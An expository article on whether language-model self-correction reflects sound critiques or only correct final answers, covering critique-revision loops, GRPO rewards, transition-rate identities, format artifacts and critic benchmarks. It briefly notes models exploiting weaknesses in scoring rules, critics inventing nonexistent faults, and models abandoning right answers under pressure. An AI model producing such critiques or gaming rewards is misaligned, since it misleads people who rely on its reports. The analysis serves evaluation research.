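# Does Self-Correction in Language Models Reflect Good Critiques or Only Correct Final Answers?

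## The loop of answer, critique and revision

In self-correction, a language model answers a question, critiques its answer, and then revises it. Researchers usually score the procedure by how often the revised answer is right, which they check against an answer key or with tests. That score can rise for several reasons. The critique may have found a real mistake, which the model then fixed. The model may also have ignored a mistaken critique, or benefited from a second try that the critique did nothing to help. Anyone who wants to rely on the critique itself needs to know which of these happened, and cannot tell from the final score.

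A single round involves four texts: the question x, the first answer y0, the critique c and the revised answer y1. The critic is the model that reads x and y0 and writes c. The reviser is the model that reads x, y0 and c and writes y1. One model may play both parts. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) used three different prompts to have the same model answer, comment and rewrite. It repeated the loop up to four times, stopping earlier if the feedback signalled that the answer needed no more work. Other papers call the reviser the actor, the generator or the refiner.

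The reviser still has the question, so it can reach y1 by re-solving, which means working the problem afresh without using the critique or the first answer. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, accounted for a similar possibility by training their models on both "conditional refinement", where the model must address a given critique, and "direct refinement", where it improves the answer without one. If direct refinement does as well as conditional refinement, the critique has added nothing.

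Loops also differ in the information available to the critic. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defines intrinsic self-correction, in which the model revises with no outside information about whether y0 was right. Other loops provide outside feedback, such as the error message of a program that crashed, a page from a search engine, a person's remark or, in the extreme case, the answer key. A failed unit test already shows that the program is wrong, so the critic only has to explain why. Some researchers instead train a model specifically as a critic. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the critic comments on computer programs, a generator model rewrites them, and during training a sandbox runs the rewritten programs to see whether they work. After training, such a critic may have no new evidence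 about the answer it is judging and rely only on what it learned.

Early results were mixed. Madaan and colleagues reported in 2023 that Self-Refine raised scores by about 20 percentage points on average over seven tasks. In grade-school mathematics, however, it moved ChatGPT only from 74.8% to 75.0%, and the model's feedback on 94% of the problems was that everything looked good. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) described an agent that turns a signal of success or failure into a written reflection and keeps it for the next attempt. The agent gained 20% on the question-answering set HotpotQA, but there the signal came from checking its answers against the answer key. Huang and colleagues tested self-correction with and without such a key. On the word problems of GSM8K, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% when the answer key was used to decide when to stop revising, but without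 the key it fell to 75.1% after one round and 74.7% after two. They also traced one of Self-Refine's gains to a weak first prompt, which had not clearly asked for all the required words. In 2024, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues) surveyed the field and found no sound demonstration of prompted models correcting themselves in general tasks. Self-correction succeeded with reliable outside feedback, with large-scale further training, or in tasks whose answers are unusually easy to check. The survey identified writing the feedback as the bottleneck and advised researchers to judge its quality directly. Self-correction without outside feedback still spread, and *The Calibration Floor* (2026) describes it as a standard pattern. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) found across 29 open-weight models that a second pass both corrects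 errors and overturns right answers.

### Five routes through one problem

A small piece of arithmetic shows how much a final score can hide. If n leaves remainder 2 on division by 7, what is the remainder of (n+2)(n+4)(n+6)? One may put 2 in place of n, which gives 4 × 6 × 8 = 192. Since 192 is 27 × 7 + 3, the remainder is 3. Suppose that the first answer gets as far as 192 and then reduces it, wrongly, to 1. (The problem and the slip come from Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*.) The round might then go in any of these ways:

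| Case | Critique c | What the reviser does | y1 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "The last step is wrong: 192 is 27 × 7 + 3" | Redoes the last step accordingly | 3 | Right |
| B | "n+2 should be 5" | Ignores this and recomputes | 3 | Right |
| C | "There may be an error" | Recomputes | 3 | Right |
| D | The same true critique as in A | Fails to carry it out | 1 | Wrong |
| E | "The answer is 3" | Copies the number | 3 | Right |

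Case A is the only one in which an accurate description of the mistake leads to its correction. The critique in B is false, because n+2 leaves remainder 4. A reviser that followed it would have computed 5 × 6 × 8 = 240, which leaves remainder 2, so the revision succeeds because the reviser ignores the critique. In C the critique does little more than prompt another attempt. D shows a failure of uptake, the term for whether the reviser makes the change the critic requested. E is harder to classify. The critique is true and plainly caused the correct revision, but it doesn't identify an error, because the critic solved the problem and the reviser copied the answer. If the critic had written "the answer is 5", the same copying would have produced a wrong answer.

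Madaan and colleagues found something close to cases A, B and D when they read 70 examples by hand, 35 successes and 35 failures, from mathematics and code optimisation. In 61% of the successes, accurate feedback had guided a precise fix. In another 33%, the feedback was partly incorrect but the reviser still corrected the output. Most failures came from feedback that misplaced the error or proposed the wrong remedy; in 6% of failures, the feedback was good but the reviser carried it out incorrectly. The sample is small, and 61% is an upper bound on the share of successes that accurate critiques produced, since a reviser that solves a problem afresh can arrive at the same fix the critique recommended.

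### Verdicts, reasons and two kinds of check

A critique usually gives a verdict on whether the answer is right or wrong, and supports it with reasons, which are the faults it names. In case B, the verdict is true because the first answer is wrong, but the reason is false. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) similarly separates detecting an error, locating it and correcting it. Giving a verdict requires only detection, while giving reasons also requires locating the error. The sentence "there may be an error" falls short of detection because it doesn't claim that the answer is wrong.

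A model can easily reach the right verdict by luck, because there are only two possible verdicts. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured how often this happens in a related task, where a model compares two responses, writes a critique and names the better one. In one example, the model rightly prefers one of two accounts of the French Revolution, but it does so because that account is better structured, and it declares both factually correct. The human critic had objected to historical inaccuracies in the other account. Flawed critiques accompanied right choices 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When models solved mathematical problems, by contrast, right answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare, since few invalid derivations produce the right number. The researchers identified flawed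 critiques by comparing them with a human one, so a sound objection that the human had not thought of could count as a flaw, but the contrast between the two tasks is still large. In self-correction, a correct y1 in mathematics is therefore good evidence for the reasoning inside y1, but much weaker evidence for the reasoning inside c, which the reviser was free to ignore.

An outcome check tests only the answer, using an answer key, unit tests or, for an essay, a quality score. Applied to y1, it gives full marks to A, B, C and E and none to D. A process-based judgement assesses the critique or the reasoning separately from the final answer, so it would distinguish the true critique in A from the false one in B. However, a person or another model must decide whether the named fault exists, and may decide wrongly. An outcome check with a reliable key is appealing largely because it avoids that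 risk.

Even those who look at the process disagree about case D. If a critique is judged by its truth, the one in D deserves the same credit as the one in A. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, argue that a critique's usefulness depends on the reviser acting on it, so a correct remark is poor guidance if it is too abstract or difficult for that reviser. Both positions are reasonable, for different readers. A person checking the arithmetic would find the critique in D as informative as the one in A.

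### How a reward becomes a habit

The choice of check matters more when researchers use the check for training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a scoring rule assigns it a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward outputs more probable and low-reward outputs less probable. Because the reward comes without an explanation, it doesn't show which earlier step or text deserves credit for a good final result. Working this out is called credit assignment, and it is especially hard in a loop with a critic and a reviser, because the score depends on both the critique and the revision.

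Much recent work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An earlier algorithm, PPO, needed a second model, typically about as large as the first, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO dispenses with it. For each input the model writes several outputs (64 in the DeepSeekMath experiments), and the algorithm scores each one against the rest of its group:

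advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes an output more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. With outcome rewards, every word of an output receives the same advantage, so if a critique has nine true sentences and one false one, training raises or lowers the probability of all ten together. *DeepSeekMath* also tried process supervision, which scores each step of the reasoning. If all outputs in a group earn the same reward, the group provides no training signal because none of them is above or below the average. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) therefore keeps only groups that contain at least one right and one wrong answer.

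A model trained on reward alone can drift into text that exploits weaknesses in the scoring rule, so GRPO usually subtracts a penalty that grows as the model's word probabilities move away from those of a reference model, typically a copy from before the reinforcement learning began. This is called a KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the distance between two sets of probabilities. Some recipes omit it, as *Reasoning Curriculum* does to encourage exploration. The penalty keeps a critic's prose close to the reference model's, but it does not depend on whether the prose is true.

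Suppose the five critiques in the table form one group, all written for the same x and y0, and the reward is 1 if y1 is right and 0 otherwise. The average reward is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the critiques in A, B, C and E each get an advantage of +0.5, and the one in D gets −2. "n+2 should be 5" therefore gets the same advantage as the correct diagnosis in A. But the critiques in A and D are the same text, which receives +0.5 once and −2 once, so training makes it less probable, while "there may be an error" becomes more probable. Kim and colleagues warn that a generic critique can get a high reward when the revision improves for unrelated reasons, and that a well-aimed one can get too little when the reviser fails to carry it out.

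Five outputs are only a toy example. Over thousands of groups, a critique that raises the chance of a correct revision will receive a higher average reward than one that does not, which is the argument for rewarding critics by results. Averaging helps less when the reviser can solve the problem without the critique. If the reviser reaches the answer 3 equally often after a true critique, a false one and an empty one, all three receive the same average reward, no matter how many groups the researchers collect.

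### Where no answer key exists

Critiques matter beyond raising scores on problems with known answers, because people use them mainly where they have no answer key, as with a summary of a long document or a program too large to test fully. Saunders and colleagues asked people to find faults in summaries and showed some of them up to eight critiques written by a model. Those who saw critiques found about 50% more faults. When the writer of a summary had deliberately planted a flaw that was hard to detect, readers with critiques found it 45% of the time, against 27% for readers without them. The writers of these misleading summaries judged 71% of the faults reported with critiques to be valid, against 73% of those reported without, so the extra criticisms were mostly valid.

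The readers in that experiment could check the source text. With harder material, the critique may be nearly all a person has to go on, so an invented fault can mislead them. Mathematical proofs are an example, since every step must be valid and there is often no final number to check. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) therefore trains a verifier to find faults in proofs, rather than relying only on rewards for final answers. The training also includes meta-verification, which checks whether the faults named in a critique exist and justify its verdict. This substantially reduced the number of faults the verifier made up.

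## Measuring self-correction by counting changed answers

Comparing each answer before and after revision reveals more than comparing overall accuracy. An answer can go from right to right, right to wrong, wrong to right or wrong to wrong. The net gain in accuracy is the share of problems that went from wrong to right minus the share that went from right to wrong. A net gain near zero can mean that the reviser left nearly every answer alone, or that it fixed about as many answers as it spoiled. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 35.0% before revision and 34.5% after it on the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a set of hard reasoning problems. Yet 12.75% of all problems went from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong, so revision changed whether the answer was correct on more than a quarter of the problems.

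### Two rates behind one change in accuracy

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, condensed the four transitions into two rates. The Confidence Level is the chance that a model is right after revision, given that it was right before. The Critique Score is the chance that it is right after revision, given that it was wrong before. Accuracy after revision is an average of the two, weighted by how often the first answer was right:

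later accuracy = first accuracy × P(right after | right before) + (1 − first accuracy) × P(right after | wrong before)

The identity is exact, because every right revised answer replaced either a right first answer or a wrong one.

Before training Gemini 1.5 Flash to revise its answers, Kumar and colleagues found that it solved 52.6% of a set of mathematics problems at the first attempt and 41.4% at the second. Between attempts, 15.8% of all the problems went from right to wrong and 4.6% from wrong to right, a net loss of 11.2 points. The model therefore kept 36.8 of its 52.6 points of right answers, a rate of about 0.70, and fixed 4.6 of the 47.4 points of wrong ones, a rate of about 0.10. With these rates, the identity gives a second-attempt accuracy of 0.526 × 0.700 + 0.474 × 0.097 = 0.414.

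Some papers report changed answers as shares of all problems, and others as shares of the initially right or wrong answers. The two measures can differ greatly. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* defines its figures as fractions of the initially right or wrong programs, but they add up only as shares of all programs. When its untrained model critiqued itself, 1.82% of all programs went from right to wrong. Only 7.88% were right to begin with, so the model lost almost a quarter of its correct programs.

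Whether revision pays also depends on how many right answers there are to lose. Fixes and losses balance when

first accuracy = P(right after | wrong before) ÷ (1 − P(right after | right before) + P(right after | wrong before))

For Gemini 1.5 Flash this break-even point is about 24%, far below where it started. A model's score can fall even if the model isn't bad at revising. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, Yang and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B rose from 71.0% to 78.1% while GPT-4 Turbo fell from 93.6% to 92.1%. Llama fixed 44.9% of its wrong answers and kept 91.7% of its right ones, compared with 23.9% and 96.8% for GPT-4 Turbo. These rates put the break-even point at about 84% for Llama and 88% for GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo lost accuracy because it started above its break-even point, even though that point is higher than Llama's.

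The two rates also tend to move in opposite directions. A prompt that encouraged Llama 3 8B to look for errors raised its average Critique Score over three test sets from 29.3% to 48.7% but lowered its Confidence Level from 90.9% to 67.8%. A prompt that stressed confidence raised the Confidence Level to 96.2% and lowered the Critique Score to 14.6%. A model can thus get a better Critique Score just by changing its answers more often.

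The Critique Score can be computed without a critique. In their main experiments, Yang and colleagues prompted the models to revise by asking the question again, and Llama's 44.9% comes from that setting.

### Repeated revision as a two-state chain

If the two rates stay the same from round to round, one can apply the identity repeatedly. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* treats the process as a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the present one, with "right" and "wrong" as its two states. Let p_cc be the chance that a right answer stays right, and p_cw the chance that a wrong answer becomes right. Accuracy settles at the level a that another round leaves unchanged, where a = a × p_cc + (1 − a) × p_cw. Solving for a gives

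limit = p_cw ÷ (1 − p_cc + p_cw)

which is the break-even point again. A model that starts below it improves towards it, and a model that starts above it declines towards it. At the rates measured for Gemini 1.5 Flash, endless revision would take accuracy down to about 24%.

Suppose a model starts with an accuracy of 0.1. With p_cc = 0.7 and p_cw = 0.15, it reaches 0.205 after one round and 0.263 after two, and approaches 0.33. With rates of 0.9 and 0.3, it reaches 0.36 and then 0.516, and approaches 0.75. The limit does not depend on the starting accuracy, so a model that began at 0.9 would approach the same value under the same rates. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to the limit by p_cc − p_cw, which is 0.55 in the first example and 0.6 in the second. If the rates are equal, accuracy reaches the limit in one round, because the chance of a right answer no longer depends on whether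 the previous one was right. Revising then amounts to sampling a new answer independently of the old one.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, tested the chain on eight models and eight datasets. They estimated the rates from a single round and compared the predicted curve with five actual rounds. The curves matched fairly closely, and the models converged to the same final value even when the researchers altered the starting accuracy. The theory also explains why an answer key helps so much. If a key prevents the reviser from changing right answers, p_cc is 1 and the limit is 100% for any p_cw above zero, so even a model that rarely fixes anything will appear to correct itself steadily. Huang and colleagues removed this advantage when they took the key away. The theory assumes that the model sees only its latest answer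 and that the rates stay the same between rounds. The experiments again repeated the question instead of supplying a critique.

Equal rates point to independent sampling, but unequal rates do not rule it out. For example, a model might solve half of the questions in a test 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. If it answers every question twice without seeing its first answers, its accuracy is 50% both times. But its right first answers come mostly from the easy half, so 82% of them are followed by another right answer, compared with 18% of its wrong ones. A table of transitions would therefore count 18% of its mistakes as fixed, even though the model never reviewed them.

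### Recent counts

*MatSciBench* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,340 college-level problems from ten materials science textbooks. Five models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, answered questions, looked for problems in their answers and then revised them. Revision worsened 342 answers and improved 233, a net loss of 2.1 points. When a right answer became wrong, the main cause in 69.6% of cases was that the model had identified a nonexistent problem. When a wrong answer stayed wrong, the model most often just repeated it (56.1% of cases). Accuracy fell by 2.6 points on easy questions and 1.1 on hard ones, as expected from the identity, since the models had more right answers to lose on easy questions. All five models date from 2025 or earlier and do not reason at length before answering, so the balance may differ for current models.

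The effect of revision also depends on the task. Stav and colleagues tested five models on SAT, where the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. These values can be very hard to find but are easy to check. Mistral Large rose from 34.6% to 65.0%, with revision fixing 32.5% of all problems and spoiling 2.1%, the highest spoiled share of any model on SAT. On the other question sets with a single correct answer, that share reached 13.25%. Easy checking is a plausible explanation for the difference, but SAT is only one test, and the procedure also differed. The models revised directly on SAT but wrote a critique first on the other sets, so the largest gains came without a separate critique.

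Their figures also include a gain that looks much less impressive when converted to conditional rates. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 11.0% to 13.5%. Only 2.5% of all problems were right both times, so the model kept only 23% of its right answers. Its accuracy still rose because it corrected 12% of its wrong answers, which were far more numerous. With rates this low, many of the changes are probably guesses.

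The harm from editing a correct program depends on how the edited program behaves when it runs. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, had six models review short Python and Java programs, explain each rejection and propose a fix. When they rightly rejected a buggy program, 93.1% of the reviews produced a fix that passed the tests. When they rejected a program labelled correct, 17.5% of 406 fixes failed the tests or did not run.

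Many of those labels were wrong. Farrag's later checks exposed defects in 79 programs that had already passed a label audit. Correcting the labels reduced the share of correct programs that the reviewers rejected from 16.0% to 5.9%. But the edits that remained after excluding the defective programs looked worse, with 35 of 121 (28.9%, 95% confidence interval 14% to 44%) doing harm. Label errors can therefore distort both the number of false alarms and the damage each one seems to do.

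The other 86 of those 121 edits left the program passing its tests. In each case, the reviewer had rejected a program with no confirmed defect. In a table of transitions, these cases count as right to right, the same as if the reviewer had approved the program.

### When revision only repairs the format

Some changes in accuracy have nothing to do with the content of an answer. A grading program has to find the final answer in the model's text, and usually marks the answer wrong if it finds none. If a model runs out of space before stating its answer and then states it in the revision, the grader records a change from wrong to right. *The Calibration Floor* separates such cases with a second exact identity:

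change in accuracy = content + format recovery − format loss

Each term is a share of all problems. Content is the share whose answer went from wrong to right minus the share whose answer went from right to wrong, counting only problems where the grader could read both answers. Format recovery is the share where the grader could read only the revised answer, and that answer was right. Format loss is the share where the grader could read only the first answer, and that answer was right.

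The study applied this to 29 combinations of model and task, mostly with versions of Qwen3.5 ranging from 0.8 to 9 billion parameters. In 12 of them, the grader could not read at least 5% of the first answers, and there the format terms usually outweighed the content term. Four results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, show the pattern (changes are in percentage points):

| Model | First answers the grader could not read | Total change | Content | Total change with a forced readable answer |
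|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B | 19.8% | +14.5 | +0.8 | +5.3 |
| 4B | 18.8% | +10.5 | 0.0 | +4.8 |
| 2B | 22.7% | +8.0 | −2.3 | −0.3 |
| 0.8B | 14.3% | +2.0 | −2.3 | −1.7 |

The content term accounts for less than one point of the 9B model's 14.5-point gain, so the gain is little evidence of self-correction. For the two smallest models, revision raised the score but made the readable answers worse.

Format effects can also make revision look harmful. Under an earlier set of prompts, models often ran out of space or copied a placeholder instead of filling in the answer. Revising appeared to lower the 2B model's MMLU score by 5.3 points with those prompts and raise it by 8.0 with repaired ones. The content term stayed small in both cases. Most of the difference came from whether the unreadable text was in the revised answer or the first one.

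The last column of the table comes from an experiment on the cause. The researchers kept all of the model's existing reasoning, appended a short request for the final answer, and allowed only valid answers as output. In the eight combinations with the most unreadable first answers, this procedure closed a median of 71% of the gap between the total change and the content term. The 9B model still gained 5.3 points, so either some real corrections were among the unreadable answers, or the added request itself produced a few better answers.

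Self-correction also changed the content of some answers, not only their format. On the short factual questions of TriviaQA, the 4B and 9B models made small but real content gains of one to five points. In five of six tests, the 0.8B and 2B models changed 7% to 20% of their readable answers, and the net effect was harmful. *The Calibration Floor* also tested two far larger models and found a content term of exactly zero in all five tests, but four of those tests had too many unreadable answers to meet the study's own standard. Unless a transition table includes the number of answers the grader failed to read, a reported correction may be a formatting repair.

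### Scoring the verdict or the correction

Transition counts measure the whole self-correction loop. Benchmarks for critics are meant to evaluate the critique itself, but critiques have no answer key, so benchmark designers score something else that has one.

In *CRITICBENCH*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) asked 17 models which of about 3,800 answers, drawn from 15 datasets, were wrong. They scored these judgments with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged answers that are really wrong) with recall (the share of wrong answers that the model flags). The model's reasons do not affect the score. The benchmark also measures accuracy after correction, but as a separate stage, and the two results can diverge. With a few worked examples in its prompt, Llama 2 70B Chat scored 59.9 as a critic, against 50.8 for random guessing, but its corrections lowered accuracy from 48.4% to 44.8%.

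Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RealCritic*, tested how well a right verdict indicates a good critique. They had a model critique attempted solutions to mathematics problems from CriticBench, then asked graduate students in technical subjects to judge the critiques. The verdict was right in 81.3% of the critiques. But 26.0% of all critiques combined a right verdict with a poor analysis, for example one that missed the real error, so almost a third of the right verdicts came with a poor analysis. The study also counted 14.6% of critiques as good despite a wrong verdict, but that number is less reliable. The students marked down a critique with a wrong verdict only if its analysis contradicted the verdict, so a critique that called a correct solution wrong could pass as good if its analysis supported that verdict.

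In RealCritic, a model critiques a solution step by step and then writes a corrected version. It gets credit only if the corrected version reaches the right answer. About half of the solutions taken from other models are already right, so a critic that approved all of them would score about 50% on that part.

There are good reasons for this choice. Five of RealCritic's eight tasks use open-ended mathematics problems, whose answers are harder to guess than a verdict of right or wrong. A final answer can also be checked automatically, whereas a critique can be worded in many acceptable ways. People ask for critiques largely to improve their work, and Tang and colleagues argue that a critique's value lies in the improvement it produces. Finally, half of the solutions are already correct, so a critic that raises false alarms loses points whenever it changes a correct answer to a wrong one.

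Scoring the correction still has the problems of transition counts. Of the six models that Tang and colleagues tested, only OpenAI's o1-mini did better on average after critiquing itself, rising from 59.3% to 62.6%, while the others lost between 1.8 and 5.1 points. Its largest gains look odd because its first scores were so low. On the science questions of ARC it rose from 68.1% to 87.5%, although the five other models all first scored above 86%. On college mathematics it rose from 20.1% to 44.1%, although every other model started above 40%. It seems unlikely that a strong reasoning model was so much worse than the rest at answering the first time. Repairing the format of its answers, rather than their content, would produce this pattern, but we can't tell from the published scores whether that happened.

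A model can also solve the problem itself and attach a critique it doesn't use. To guard against this, Tang and colleagues instructed models to keep the steps before the first error. They had experts review 100 examples, and 98% followed the required format. But a model can follow the format and still solve the problem from scratch. When all the supplied solutions were wrong, Llama 3.1 70B corrected 85% of them on GSM8K but fewer than 20% on the two hardest mathematics sets. The eight tasks ranked in almost the same order by its success at correcting solutions as by its success at solving problems unaided.

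### Cases A to E in a table of transitions

The five cases from the remainder problem show what would remain hidden even if every answer were readable and every label correct. All five start from the same wrong answer:

| Case | Critique | Transition | Credit for the verdict | Credit for the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | True diagnosis | Wrong to right | Yes | Yes |
| B | False diagnosis | Wrong to right | Yes | Yes |
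| C | "There may be an error" | Wrong to right | No clear verdict | Yes |
| D | True diagnosis, badly carried out | Wrong to wrong | Yes | No |
| E | "The answer is 3" | Wrong to right | Yes, by implication | Yes |

Scoring the verdict as well as the correction is an improvement, because the critique in D then gets some credit and the one in C loses some. But A and B still get the same marks in every column, even though one critique is true and the other is false.

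If the reviser succeeds equally often after true and false diagnoses, the Critique Score and the limit of the chain would be the same for both, and neither more data nor more training groups would separate them. To tell such critiques apart, someone has to read them, or give the reviser a different critique of the same answer and see whether the revision changes.

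## Correct revisions that do not depend on the critique

A reviser can correct a wrong answer without help from the critique. It may do better on a second attempt by chance, or it may be a stronger model than the one that wrote the first answer. In a multiple-choice test, it can rule out the option already tried. Being told only that the first answer was wrong can also be enough. Researchers can measure how often such corrections occur by removing the critique and counting how many corrections remain.

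### Repeated guesses and a reliable checker

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) reports an early test of this kind on GPT-4, then among the strongest models. The test used puzzles whose solutions a program can check exactly. In the Game of 24, the solver combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, it colours the points of a network so that no two connected points match. In Blocksworld, it plans the moves that rearrange stacks of blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld presents the same problems with their terms replaced by unrelated words.

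GPT-4 attempted 100 problems of each kind. In one setup it also checked and criticised its own answers. In others, a sound checker, meaning a program that accepts every right solution and rejects every wrong one, gave feedback at several levels of detail. Finally, the researchers gave GPT-4 no feedback and repeated the same question, with no record of its earlier attempts, until the checker accepted an answer or the tries ran out.

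| Setup | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 5% | 16% | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-4 criticises itself | 3% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Sound checker: only "wrong" | 36% | 38% | 60% | 10% |
| Sound checker: first error | 38% | 37% | 87% | 8% |
| Sound checker: all errors | – | 34% | 83% | 6% |
| Same question, up to 15 tries, sound checker | 28% | 40% | 68% | 9% |
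| Same question, up to 25 tries, sound checker | 42% | 44% | 72% | 14% |
| Most common of 15 answers, no checker | 6% | 14% | 42% | 4% |

Self-critique lowered the solve rate in every domain tested except Blocksworld, largely because GPT-4 rejected correct answers. In a separate test, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings and 100 of 103 correct Mystery Blocksworld plans. When GPT-4 rejects a correct answer, the loop continues and often ends on a worse one. The critiques were also poor, and in graph colouring they often cited connections that did not exist. In ordinary Blocksworld, where self-critique helped, GPT-4 rejected only 15% of correct plans.

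Like the answer key discussed earlier, a sound checker protects every right answer, so one success among many tries is enough. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each independent try, its chance of solving it at least once in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

For p = 5% and k = 15, this is 54%. GPT-4 reached only 28% in the Game of 24, because problems differ in difficulty and extra tries do little for those it almost never solves. That is still more than five times as many problems as it solved with one answer, and it read no criticism. The last row of the table shows that the guesses would have achieved little without the checker, because right answers lose a majority vote when they are rare, while a sound checker can pick out even a single one.

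Stechly and colleagues concluded that the content of the feedback mattered much less than earlier work had claimed. Three of their four columns support this, but the Blocksworld results do not. Naming the first error in a Blocksworld plan raised the solve rate to 87%, compared with 60% for the bare message "wrong" and 72% for 25 fresh tries. The 27-point gap between the two kinds of feedback, on 100 problems, is too large to be chance. Accurate details about what was wrong evidently helped GPT-4 repair its plans, though they did little for its colourings.

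GPT-4's solve rates are now mainly of historical interest. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), GPT-3.5 solved none of the planning tasks, while GPT-5 solved 205 in their standard wording and 152 in a disguised one. Some of the models' valid plans had more than 200 steps. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) describes GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as level with LAMA, a strong conventional planning program, on standard benchmarks. A loop that starts from such a model has far fewer errors to fix. But these results measure planning, and a model that plans well may still be a poor critic of its own plans. The advantage of a sound checker follows from the formula above, so it doesn't depend on which generation of model is used.

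### Elimination and the news that an answer was wrong

Stechly and colleagues chose puzzles with many possible answers because multiple-choice questions make correction too easy. A model that never repeats an answer can solve any question with n options after being correctly told it is wrong at most n − 1 times, so a yes-or-no question takes at most one correction. With four options, a model that guesses at random without repeating an answer would score 25% at first, 50% after one round of such feedback, 75% after two and 100% after three.

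Chang and Geng (2026), in *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, measured the effect of telling a model that its answer is wrong separately from the effect of giving it reasons. They gave models short scenarios with a causal claim, such as that printing money caused Germany's hyperinflation in the 1920s, and asked whether the claim was valid, yes or no. Their method critiques the model's causal reasoning, for example by pointing out a common cause that the model overlooked. In the main experiment, GPT-4 Turbo fixed 31.4% of its wrong answers when asked "Are you sure?" and 90.5% after a critique. But the critique prompt also told the model that it had judged the claim incorrectly.

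A later experiment separated the two, using 170 wrong answers by GPT-4 Turbo and about 1,350 by GPT-5.2, plus about 49 right answers per model for each message. Some critiques were explanations that came with the benchmark. GPT-4o wrote the others from the scenario and the model's reasoning, without seeing the correct answer.

| Message | GPT-4 Turbo: wrong answers fixed | GPT-4 Turbo: right answers overturned | GPT-5.2: wrong answers fixed | GPT-5.2: right answers overturned |
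|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 53.5% | 6.1% | 93.8% | 0.0% |
| "Incorrect", no critique | 81.8% | 30.6% | 84.5% | 30.0% |
| "Incorrect" and GPT-4o's critique | 84.7% | 10.2% | 91.4% | 27.1% |
| "Incorrect" and the benchmark's critique | 89.4% | 6.1% | 92.6% | 14.3% |
| GPT-4o's critique alone | 55.9% | 0.0% | 93.1% | 0.0% |

Giving GPT-4 Turbo the benchmark's critique and the word "incorrect" fixed 36 percentage points more of the errors than asking "Are you sure?" did. The word "incorrect" alone accounted for 28 of those points. It also made the model abandon 30.6% of its right answers, so much of the apparent correction was probably deference.

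Adding a critique reduced this harm, but by very different amounts. GPT-4o's critique cut the share of right answers overturned from 30.6% to 10.2% for GPT-4 Turbo, but only from 30.0% to 27.1% for GPT-5.2, a difference of one or two answers. The benchmark's critique reduced the harm more for both models, but its source had the advantage of knowing the correct answer, so the critique could contradict a false claim that the model was wrong. Without the word "incorrect", GPT-4o's critique overturned no right answers, although with only 49 tests the true rate could be around 6%.

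Without an answer key, someone would have to send these messages after every answer, and the identity from "Measuring self-correction by counting changed answers" gives the resulting accuracy. GPT-4 Turbo initially judged 87.5% of the claims correctly. At the rates in the table, the bare message "incorrect" would lower its accuracy to about 71%, while GPT-4o's critique alone would raise it to about 94%. The bare message looks effective only when the sender already knows which answers are wrong.

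The GPT-5.2 figures are less trustworthy than those from GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-5.2 got 3.7% of the scenarios wrong in February 2026 but about 99% in April, with the same prompt and scoring. Chang and Geng suspect that the provider changed the model, and advise against comparing the two runs. A model that gets 99% of yes-or-no questions wrong could do almost perfectly by reversing every answer, so it is unsurprising that every message, even "Are you sure?", fixed most of the errors. It is also unclear where the 49 right answers came from, since the April run would have produced so few.

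### Re-solving by a stronger model

When one model revises another's work, the reviser may succeed because it could have answered the question by itself. Ning, Li and Yu (2026), in *Revision or Re-Solving?*, designed an experiment to measure this. They compared accuracy in four conditions:

- **First:** the first model answers the question.
- **Direct:** the reviser answers the same question without seeing the first answer.
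- **Blank:** the reviser gets instructions to review and improve an answer, but the answer is an empty placeholder.
- **Revised:** the reviser gets the same instructions with the real first answer.

For multiple-choice questions, the placeholder consisted of two generic sentences and an arbitrary letter. For programming problems, it was a stub, a piece of valid code that does nothing. The total gain then splits into three parts:

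revised − first = (direct − first) + (blank − direct) + (revised − blank)

Direct minus first is the re-solving effect, which measures how much better the reviser is at answering by itself. Blank minus direct is the scaffold effect, which comes from the review instructions and the shape of the placeholder. Revised minus blank is the content effect, which measures what the real first answer adds. The three effects add up exactly to revised minus first, because the direct and blank terms cancel.

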